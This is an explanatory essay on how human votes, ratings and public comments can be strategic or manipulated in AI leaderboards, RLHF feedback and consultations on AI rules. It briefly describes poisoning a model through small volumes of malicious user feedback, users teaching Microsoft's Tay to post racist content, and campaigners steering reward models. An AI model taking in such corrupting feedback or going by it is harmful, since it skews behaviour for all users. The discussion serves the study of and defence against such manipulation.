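Suspicious voting patterns can also come from sincere votes. In a surge of votes on 23 July, one model won 91 of 92 matches on Arabic TTS Arena, which ranks software that reads Arabic text aloud. Rashad's *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* describes an audit that found the votes legitimate, because the model was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic. A proposed filter would have dropped the model from second place to fifteenth, discounting sincere votes because the voters had something in common. Still, a burst of votes from one region can make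 a ranking less useful to everyone else.

None of these cases confirms that someone successfully manipulated a live ranking. The simulations are good evidence that manipulation is possible, but they don't show how often it happens.

### Private testing by developers

Developers can gain an advantage even if every vote is sincere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a score inflated by chance.

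Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good versions of a model, and each gets 3,000 votes against equally good opponents. Chance will typically put each score about 6 points too high or too low, and the highest of the 50 will be about 14 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, the developer gains more by choosing the highest scorer, but part of that gain comes from finding a model that voters prefer.

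The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. Luck alone could plausibly explain Arena's figure, which is close to the 14 points that chance would produce in the example above. Gains near 100 points would require real differences between the versions.

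Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. This is true, but a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025, and suspected that only some developers knew they could run several at once. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

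Developers whose models appear more often also collect more prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena complained that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out many of them, and put the share at 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about labels, because the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only their trained parameters available to download (29.7%). Together, the two groups make up 38.6%.

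Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data helps by raising its share of a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The result is good evidence that a developer can train for Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how far a model would rise in the live ranking.

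A developer can also enter a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick reached second place, which surprised users who didn't find it that good. Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

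Under the policy, Arena also marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models as well. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private result and set a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena still shares those results only with the developer, lets the developer withdraw a version during testing, and limits the number of versions only by the site's capacity. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck from a published score, but readers still can't see how many versions the developer tried first.

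## Strategic feedback in the training of AI models

Unlike a vote on Arena, which can change a model's rank, feedback collected for training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to write the kind of answers people have chosen. Someone who wants AI models to be briefer, more cautious or kinder to her political party may therefore choose an answer to train the model that way, even if she thinks the other is better.

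### From a choice to a changed model

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe how developers usually turn people's choices into training:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a separate piece of software that can score any answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead in score means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.
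3. They adjust the original model so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the original model directly, making answers like the chosen one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. They can also train on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single answer.

One person usually has little influence, because developers pool her choices with everyone else's. Suppose honest people are evenly split between two styles of answer. If campaigners who always choose the same style supply 1% of the comparisons, support for that style rises from 50% to 50.5%. But if an obscure topic has only 20 comparisons and campaigners supply 10 of them, support on that topic rises to 75%. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a small volume of malicious user feedback can alter a model.

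Several kinds of people provide the feedback. According to Cai and Li, major AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators to compare answers. Ordinary users also contribute by choosing between two answers that ChatGPT occasionally shows them. They know better than a hired annotator what they wanted, but nobody checks whether they chose carefully. Researchers also invite panels of people from different countries or backgrounds, so the feedback reflects more than the tastes of annotators and keen users.

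### Giving up money while training an AI

The best evidence that people act differently when they know an AI will learn from them comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

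*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. These participants held out for fairer offers than the others, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept behaving the same way.

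Two experiments in an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), show how this worked. Each participant responded to 24 offers to split $10, 12 from an AI and 12 from other people. The offers gave the participant between $1 and $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair.

In the first experiment, 110 participants expected to meet the AI they were training in a later session with higher bonuses. They rejected more unfair offers than a control group of 103, but responded about the same to fair ones. They may have done this to get better offers for themselves later, so the second experiment included 107 participants who knew that only other people would meet their AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, at about the same rate as participants training an AI for themselves. TRIADS, the Washington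 University research institute that funded the work, reports similar results from a version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI.

These participants gave up very little money. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

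The training groups, but not the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them that an AI was learning from their choices. Some participants may have acted more fairly because they felt watched, regardless of what they thought the AI would learn.

### Were they being strategic?

A participant who rejects $2 to teach an AI fairness is acting strategically, unlike one who rejects it out of annoyance. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In WashU's article on the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about the future. The experiment may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

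*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested in three experiments whether people train an AI strategically. Participants trained an AI that would respond in a later session to either their own proposals or other people's. If the AI learned to accept $2 out of $10, a participant who faced it later could offer it $2 and keep $8. Participants who wanted the most money should therefore have accepted unfair offers, which paid immediately and also taught the AI to accept them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, and the paper concludes that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

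This is good evidence that participants weren't maximising their own earnings. It is weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted to teach the AI to reject unfair offers would also have rejected them. Participants in the 2024 experiments kept rejecting offers when doing so could no longer teach an AI anything, which fits intuition or habit better than deliberation.

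The experiments therefore show that people can change their behaviour when they know an AI is learning from it, but not how much of that change is strategic. Whatever the reason for the change, an AI trained on these responses would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers when they aren't training an AI.

### Misreporting or teaching?

Suppose a participant would normally accept $2 but rejects it because she wants AI models to be fair. As with the thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song, whether she is misreporting depends on the question. She is if the question is whether she wants the $2, but not if it is how an AI should divide money.

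Training feedback is often just as ambiguous. Someone asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets a long answer and a short one. She finds the long one more useful this time but chooses the short one because she thinks chatbots write too much. A developer deciding how long answers should generally be may learn more from that choice than from her sincere judgment of the two answers.

The role people are asked to take differs between data sets, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In one data set from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Arena, voters compare answers to prompts they wrote. A third data set, Community Alignment, contains choices collected from people in five countries to study how their values differ.

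Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge to measure how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The crowdworkers preferred the answer that agreed more in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made moral or personal claims that the judge considered invalid, Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

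The instructions may explain part of this difference, but the data sets also have different prompts, answers and participants. These gaps could all arise without strategic rating, because people can sincerely enjoy being agreed with. Developers could at least reduce the ambiguity by asking users separately which answer helped them more and which the model should give to other people. A user who wants to teach the model could then do so without misreporting which answer helped her more.

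### One strategic annotator among ten

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when annotators try to steer a model. In their theory, each of k annotators compares n pairs of answers. An annotator cares about the final model, not any single comparison, and misreports by choosing as though she had different tastes.

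One strategic annotator can provably make a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare produce an almost arbitrarily bad model, even when everyone supplies plenty of comparisons. The proof uses an annotator who disagrees strongly with the others. She pretends to care a lot about something that doesn't matter to anyone, including her, and uses it to push out something the others want.

In an invented example, an answer can be detailed or open with a joke, but not both. Nine annotators like detail and choose it 73% of the time, which gives it a score of 1. The tenth dislikes it just as much, so her score for detail is −1. Nobody cares about jokes. Developers estimate each person's scores separately and then average them. If the tenth annotator chooses the joke in every comparison that tests for one, her best-fitting score for jokes has no upper limit, so suppose the developers cap it at 10.

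| How the developers combine the choices | Score for detail | Score for jokes | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate scores, everyone sincere | 0.8 | 0 | detail |
| Average of separate scores, one person always chooses jokes | 0.8 | 1.0 | jokes |
| One score from everyone's pooled choices, one person always chooses jokes | 0.78 | 0.20 | detail |
| Median of separate scores, one person always chooses jokes | 1 | 0 | detail |

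By always choosing the joke, the tenth annotator gets a model that writes less detail, although nobody wanted the jokes. This works only if the developers estimate a separate score for each person. If they pool all the choices, as in the basic process that Cai and Li describe, her choices make up at most a tenth of the votes. The proof is therefore a poor guide to how much one annotator could distort a model trained on pooled choices. Pooling isn't strategyproof either, because the Bradley–Terry model, like the Borda count, is vulnerable to false second choices.

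Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that annotators can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF. The method is designed to help whoever the model serves worst, so annotators have a reason to seem worse off than they are.

### The price of complete protection

A strategyproof method, which nobody can manipulate, may produce a much worse model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, such a method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best model would provide, or a tenth if there are ten annotators.

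The proof treats training as an election in which the possible models are the candidates. Results like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then imply that a strategyproof method must either follow one annotator and ignore the rest, or choose between two outcomes fixed in advance, which may both be useless to everyone.

Suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite style that is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise style is worth 0.99 to each of them. If the developers follow any one annotator, total satisfaction is 1, while the compromise gives 9.9. Picking the annotator by lottery doesn't help, because the total is 1 whoever wins.

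The loss is this large only when following one person is very bad for the others. If all ten annotators want nearly the same thing, following any of them works well. The result also assumes that the method must resist manipulation whatever people's tastes are and whatever models are possible. Developers can do better if they rule out some of those cases and accept a small amount of manipulation.

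### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that does this, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of scores that best explains a person's choices.) It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, such as detail or jokes, along with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across annotators for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, keep every set of medians that fits within the margins of error.
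3. Judge each possible model by whichever of those sets makes it look worst, and choose the model that does best on this test.

As with the café's ratings, one person can't move the median by exaggerating, so the score for jokes stays at 0 however often the tenth annotator chooses them. The pessimism in the last step protects developers from choosing a model that looks good only because they have little evidence about it.

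This method is only approximately strategyproof. Developers have to estimate people's tastes from a limited number of choices, and errors in the estimates can shift the medians and create small opportunities to gain by misreporting. The most an annotator can gain is roughly proportional to

κ × √(d ÷ n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons are a poor test of her views on the models that could result. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit on her gain. She can't increase κ herself, because the developers choose which answers she compares. That assumption suits paid annotators better than ordinary users, who write their own prompts.

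The guarantee also requires that an answer's score be a weighted sum of known features, and that the model be able to change each feature without affecting the others. If it can't, an annotator may be able to misreport her taste for one feature to get more or less of another. The example breaks the second requirement, since an answer has no room for both detail and a joke. The median gives the right result there, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Real answers often involve similar conflicts, such as between brevity and completeness.

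When annotators are honest, the limit on how far the chosen model falls short of the best one has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d ÷ k) and k × √(d ÷ n). Adding annotators (k) reduces the first part but increases the second. If a developer recruits ten times as many, each must make 100 times as many comparisons (n) to keep the second part the same. Real projects may need fewer comparisons, because these are worst-case limits, but the method still suits a small group of annotators who each make many comparisons better than millions of users who each make one or two.

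The proof also relies on the median getting close to the mean as more people take part. That may not happen if a minority has strong needs, like the wheelchair users whose ratings left the restaurant's median unchanged.

### Weighting and paying annotators

Other proposals try to make honesty worthwhile. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) extends a method the pair first presented in 2025, which gives more weight to answers from people with a record of accuracy. Their main example is a navigation app that asks drivers which of two AI-written traffic reports is right. All drivers start with the same weight. The app trains its model on the weighted average of their answers, then adjusts the weights once road sensors show whether there was a traffic jam.

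Hao and Duan prove that drivers who want long-term influence or pay do best by reporting honestly. The platform makes more total error than it would have by following the most accurate driver, but this extra error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 times as many rounds, the average extra error per round is about a tenth as large. They also prove that a median doesn't achieve this, because it never gives full credit to the most accurate driver.

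Their proof covers people who want influence in general, but not those who want a particular result. A driver who wants less traffic outside her house might report a jam there every morning and accept that her reports will be given less weight. The method also needs a correct answer to check reports against later. California's road sensors can provide one for congestion, but there is no similar source for questions such as whether an AI model should joke about religion.

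Payments can discourage misreporting on questions without a correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several proposals build on the VCG auction method, which charges each person for the loss that her report causes other people. Suppose everyone except Ana would together get 8 units of benefit from one version of a model and 5 from another, and her report tips the decision to the second. She pays the difference of 3. If the second version is worth 4 more to her than the first, she still gains 1, but if it is worth only 2 more, exaggerating to get it would leave her worse off by 1.

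Charging people for giving feedback makes sense for advertisers bidding to influence what an AI model writes, one of the uses that Hao and Duan mention. It would be strange to charge annotators for doing their job, and few ordinary users would pay to rate a response. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

Cai and Li deal with careless feedback instead. They propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and checking how often each user prefers the stronger one. Careful users might choose it 70% of the time, while someone who clicks at random will choose it about 50% of the time, so the developer can discard her feedback. A campaigner could pass this test by answering honestly except on the topic she wants to influence. The test could also exclude a sincere user who prefers the weaker model's style.

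### When people reward something other than what they say they want

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show why a mismatch between what people say they value and how they rate answers would be poor evidence for developers trying to detect strategic feedback. They used PRISM, a public data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 AI models on a 100-point scale.

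The priorities people stated in the survey barely predicted which measurable features of the text they rewarded. When someone ranked a quality one standard deviation higher, the reward they gave to the matching feature rose by an average of only 0.09 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, mattered much more. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received about 5.6 extra points.

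Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who sincerely values facts may favour long answers without realising that length is affecting her judgement. A suspicious developer might mistake this for claiming to want facts while secretly rewarding length.

Some of the mismatch also comes from how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. They measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. When they instead used other participants' opinions of each model, the 0.09 became 0.93. People who cared about creativity did favour models that others found creative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave less credit for length in other conversations. Stated priorities are a better guide to the qualities people perceive than to the features of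 the text that a computer can count.

PRISM's participants had little obvious reason to misreport, yet there was still a gap between their stated priorities and their ratings. A developer who removed everyone with such a gap would mostly remove honest people. A better test for strategic misreporting would copy the ultimatum-game experiments and tell only a random half of the raters that their ratings will train a model.

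### Who has a reason to misreport

The four conditions for worthwhile misreporting apply differently to each group that supplies feedback. A paid annotator's most obvious stake is her pay. If her employer checks her work against other people's answers, she has reason to choose what she expects the checkers to choose, even when she disagrees. She can usually tell from the instructions which answer to favour, and she loses nothing by agreeing. An annotator who wants to push the model towards her own politics has a harder task, because she may lose her job for making unusual choices. She has more influence than a typical user, though, because she makes many more comparisons.

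Misreporting is easy for ordinary users and carries almost no risk, because nobody can check what they really thought. But most have little reason to do it, since their feedback is combined with that of many other people and any new model arrives long after the conversation that annoyed them. They may also not know which rating would get them what they want, because companies seldom explain how a particular thumbs-down will affect training. Campaigners can overcome some of these obstacles by agreeing on which answers to rate highly, particularly on topics that few other people ask about.

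Users have deliberately taught at least one public AI system to misbehave. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Treiman and colleagues recount that users taught it to write racist and antisemitic posts, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The case shows that some people will try to corrupt an AI model, but it is weak evidence of how often users misuse a thumbs-up button, because Tay learned from what people wrote to it rather than from ratings.

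Invited panels may meet more of the conditions for strategic feedback. On a panel of 100, each person supplies about 1% of the feedback and may reasonably believe that her choices matter. If the organisers invited her because of her religion or politics, she probably cares about the result and knows which way she wants to push it. A panellist who expects the other side to exaggerate has another reason to exaggerate too. Asking panellists to explain their choices to one another could make exaggeration more embarrassing, but it could also show each of them which way to exaggerate.

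None of the studies discussed here measures how often any of these groups gives strategic feedback to an AI product in public use. AI companies are in the best position to measure it, because they can change what they tell users about training and see whether the feedback changes.

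## Open calls for public input on AI

Rating an AI model's answers is an indirect way to influence its behaviour. Companies and governments also ask people directly what the rules should be, and people sometimes tell them unasked. A motivated group's influence depends largely on who gets to take part.

| How the input arrives | Who takes part | What a motivated group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open call, such as a government consultation or a company's feedback form | Anyone who hears about it | Recruit supporters, submit many times or invent people |
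| Recruited sample | People the organisers select | Very little, unless the organisers happen to select its members |
| Uninvited campaign, such as a protest hashtag | Anyone who cares enough | Attract attention and make a company worry about losing customers, though the company can ignore it |

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to choose between answers by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have members of the public write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because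 such people had caused data problems in a pilot.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After casting at least 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers turned the results into a constitution in four steps:

1. They removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which cut the list from 1,127 to 275. "The AI should report illegal activity" went because the model had no means of reporting anything.
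2. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. One group was nearly twice as large as the other.
3. Each statement's score was the share of the larger group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the smaller group that did. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that got in was 0.723.
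4. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. It is right that a small minority could not get its own principles adopted. But a majority could not simply impose its principles either, because the score requires agreement across groups, like the algorithm behind Community Notes. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.59 and it fails, although about 85% of all participants support it.

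About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both did about equally well on language and maths tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

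### Could participants have gamed it?

The instructions told participants that their input would become rules for training a chatbot, so anyone with strong views had a reason to vote strategically. The researchers settled on the cap of 95 ideas after the voting, so participants couldn't have known about it. Had they known, a participant who badly wanted one statement included could have voted against others she mildly liked, to make room for it.

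A coordinated group would have found it easier to keep a statement out than to get one in. With 38,252 votes on 275 statements, each statement received an average of about 140 votes, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. If 95% of the larger group agrees with a statement, about 76% of the smaller group must also agree for it to get in. Even if all 49 voters in the smaller group agree, 16 extra voters who join that group and disagree will keep the statement out. To get in a statement that only 20 of the 49 support, a coordinated group would need about 73 extra voters to join the smaller group and agree.

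Strangers from a survey panel are unlikely to have coordinated even sixteen votes, because all sixteen people would have had to be recruited, be shown the same statement and know how to vote. Submitting the same idea 50 times in different words would have gained nothing, because the researchers merged similar statements. Participants had some reason to misreport but little opportunity to do so effectively, and nothing in the results suggests that they tried.

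### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI took a different approach with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. They had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but never read the Spec itself.

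OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks, because the model may have agreed with participants partly as a result of its earlier training on data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges.

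Researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec to address the disagreements. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the drafts, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility". They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would help someone run large-scale political persuasion. The project changed the written rules but, unlike Anthropic's experiment, didn't compare models trained on different versions.

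A participant who wanted to influence the Spec would have had trouble knowing how. She couldn't choose the prompts, and she ranked particular answers without seeing which rule her ranking might change. Even if she guessed the rule correctly, OpenAI's reviewers could reject the result.

The same features give the organisers a lot of power. OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it didn't ask participants afterwards whether the proposed rules matched what they meant. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first 21 statements and decided which submissions were irrelevant, though they published their data so others could check. A recruited sample protects the result from outside campaigners, but people still have to trust the company that runs the process.

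### Millions of false comments on net neutrality

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they change a regulation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster access. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

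| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | more than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | more than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Source not identified | more than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry group spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. It hired marketing companies to find supporters, but they copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people had agreed to take part. One used personal details stolen in a data breach. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but said the organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in total.

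About 9.3 million false comments opposed repeal and about 8.5 million supported it, so they nearly cancelled out. Anyone who checked only for lopsided totals would have missed most of the fraud.

Counting duplicates would also have been misleading. ACUS's *Mass, Computer Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, puts the share of unique comments at about 6%, or roughly 1.3 million. If 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, about 4 million were genuine, so most of the genuine comments must also have been copies. Many people express a sincere opinion by signing a letter that somebody else wrote.

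How much harm the false comments did depends on how the FCC was supposed to use them. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm over them "over-wrought" and argues that it misunderstands this kind of rulemaking. If an agency reads comments for facts and arguments, a million copies of one argument should count no more than one copy. That is a good reason not to treat the outcome as a stolen vote, but the campaign's organisers evidently thought numbers mattered. According to internal documents, they wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. False comments can also bury useful ones, and the people whose names the companies copied may not have held the opinions attributed to them.

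### AI-written comments in 2025 and 2026

Mass campaigns are easiest to spot when the letters are identical, and software that writes a different letter for each person removes that clue. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It normally receives only a handful of comments on a proposal, but this time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. The board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5.

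The agency's staff were suspicious and contacted some of the supposed senders, about 175 according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied, and three of them said they hadn't written. The replies show that something went wrong, but five are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were false. People who had never heard of the email may also have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they took the agency's message for spam.

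GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times article, has a headline that its evidence doesn't fully support. The article says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said his company had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine emails would require only about 4% of them to respond. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees, according to the consultant behind the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rule in court.

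Similar suspicions have arisen elsewhere. Planning Magazine reports that in 2025 county commissioners in North Carolina received a series of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline, and that residents of the San Francisco Bay Area denied sending comments filed in their names on pollution rules. In the United Kingdom, an AI service offered to submit a user's objection to every housing project under review.

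*Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), warns that AI can write a slightly different comment on the same issue for each person, which makes near-duplicates harder to find. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sometimes receives tens of thousands of comments on a proposed tax rule, but GAO found that the IRS had no policy for mass comments or for comments written with AI.

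An AI-written comment can still report a person's own opinion, as when someone asks a chatbot to put her complaint into formal English. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that AI has made it easier for people to take part by helping them draft comments. California enacted the bill on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person would.

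This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it will be hard to enforce when only five people in 175 answer an agency's questions. The ban also covers only deception that uses AI, so prosecutors would need another law to charge a company that copied names into a form letter by hand.

An open call on AI rules would have the same weaknesses as these consultations, although none of them was about AI. AI companies and their critics both have a large stake in the result.

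### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o on X. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the feedback and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one account wrote 79. More than half of the accounts posted just once. Protesters sent 231 of the 598 replies in the sample to Altman.

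In about 27% of the posts, people expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Some described losing a friend, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye. In about 13%, people said they relied on it for practical purposes, such as a creative business built around its writing style. People demanded rights or a say in the decision in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, compared with 14.9% of the others.

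The posts seem sincere. Lai warns that people write for an audience on social media and may exaggerate their grief or anger, and the sample doesn't exclude automated accounts that used the hashtag. But neither point is evidence that protesters claimed to want a model they didn't care about. Posting 79 times from one account isn't a Sybil attack, because anyone can see that the posts have the same author.

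OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. This figure measures how many people used the model, not how much they cared about it, and it may understate demand. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the percentage is of all users, including those on the free version, most of them couldn't have chosen the model. And since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% would be several hundred thousand people, far more than the number of accounts in Lai's sample.

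The hashtag and the usage figure are compatible because a small minority badly wanted to keep the model, while most users had moved on or never had a preference. OpenAI's reversal in August suggests that an uninvited campaign can quickly change a company's decision, although the company may also have had complaints and cancellations that outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI retired the model six months later, which shows that such a change can be temporary.

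### Random selection or open access

Random samples are very hard for an organized campaign to dominate. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 committed supporters in a country of 250 million adults. If the government holds an open consultation and 5,000 other people respond, the supporters can supply two-thirds of the comments. If it instead selects 1,000 adults at random, there is only about a 4% chance that the sample will include even one supporter.

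For the same reason, a random sample can miss the people who have the most to lose. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's users relied on GPT-4o, a random sample of 1,000 users would contain one of them on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. From that sample, OpenAI would correctly learn that hardly anyone minded losing the model. It would be much less likely to learn that some people had come to depend on the model emotionally, which it would want to know before deciding how to retire it.

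Real samples are not fully random. The people in Anthropic's exercise had signed up to take surveys, and everyone in OpenAI's could read English. People who decline an invitation may also differ from those who accept.

Giving participants time to discuss the question would address another weakness. OpenAI found that people judged each behaviour in isolation, for instance approving of erotica without considering children's safety. Citizens' assemblies ask a small group to hear evidence and weigh such trade-offs together. That should produce better-informed opinions, but it takes far more of people's time, and those with jobs or children may be less able to take part.

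Verifying commenters would make open calls safer, but it has drawbacks. Personhood credentials could stop one person from commenting as thousands, but companies could still recruit real people to comment, which is legitimate if those people agree with what they sign. Mild checks, such as asking for a postcode, are easy to pass with false details. Stricter checks discourage people who worry about their privacy, and online comments are particularly useful to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities who can't easily attend a meeting.

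Organisers can avoid some of this trade-off by using open calls and random samples for different jobs. Anyone could submit reasons, experiences and proposed rules, and the organisers would merge duplicates, as Anthropic's researchers did. A random sample would then read the merged list, discuss it and vote. A campaign could get its argument onto the list but couldn't multiply its votes, and someone who had built her work around GPT-4o could explain what she would lose. The organisers would still control the summary that the sample reads, so they should publish every submission they leave out. For decisions that affect a few people severely, they could also recruit a sample of those people, who would have more reason to exaggerate.
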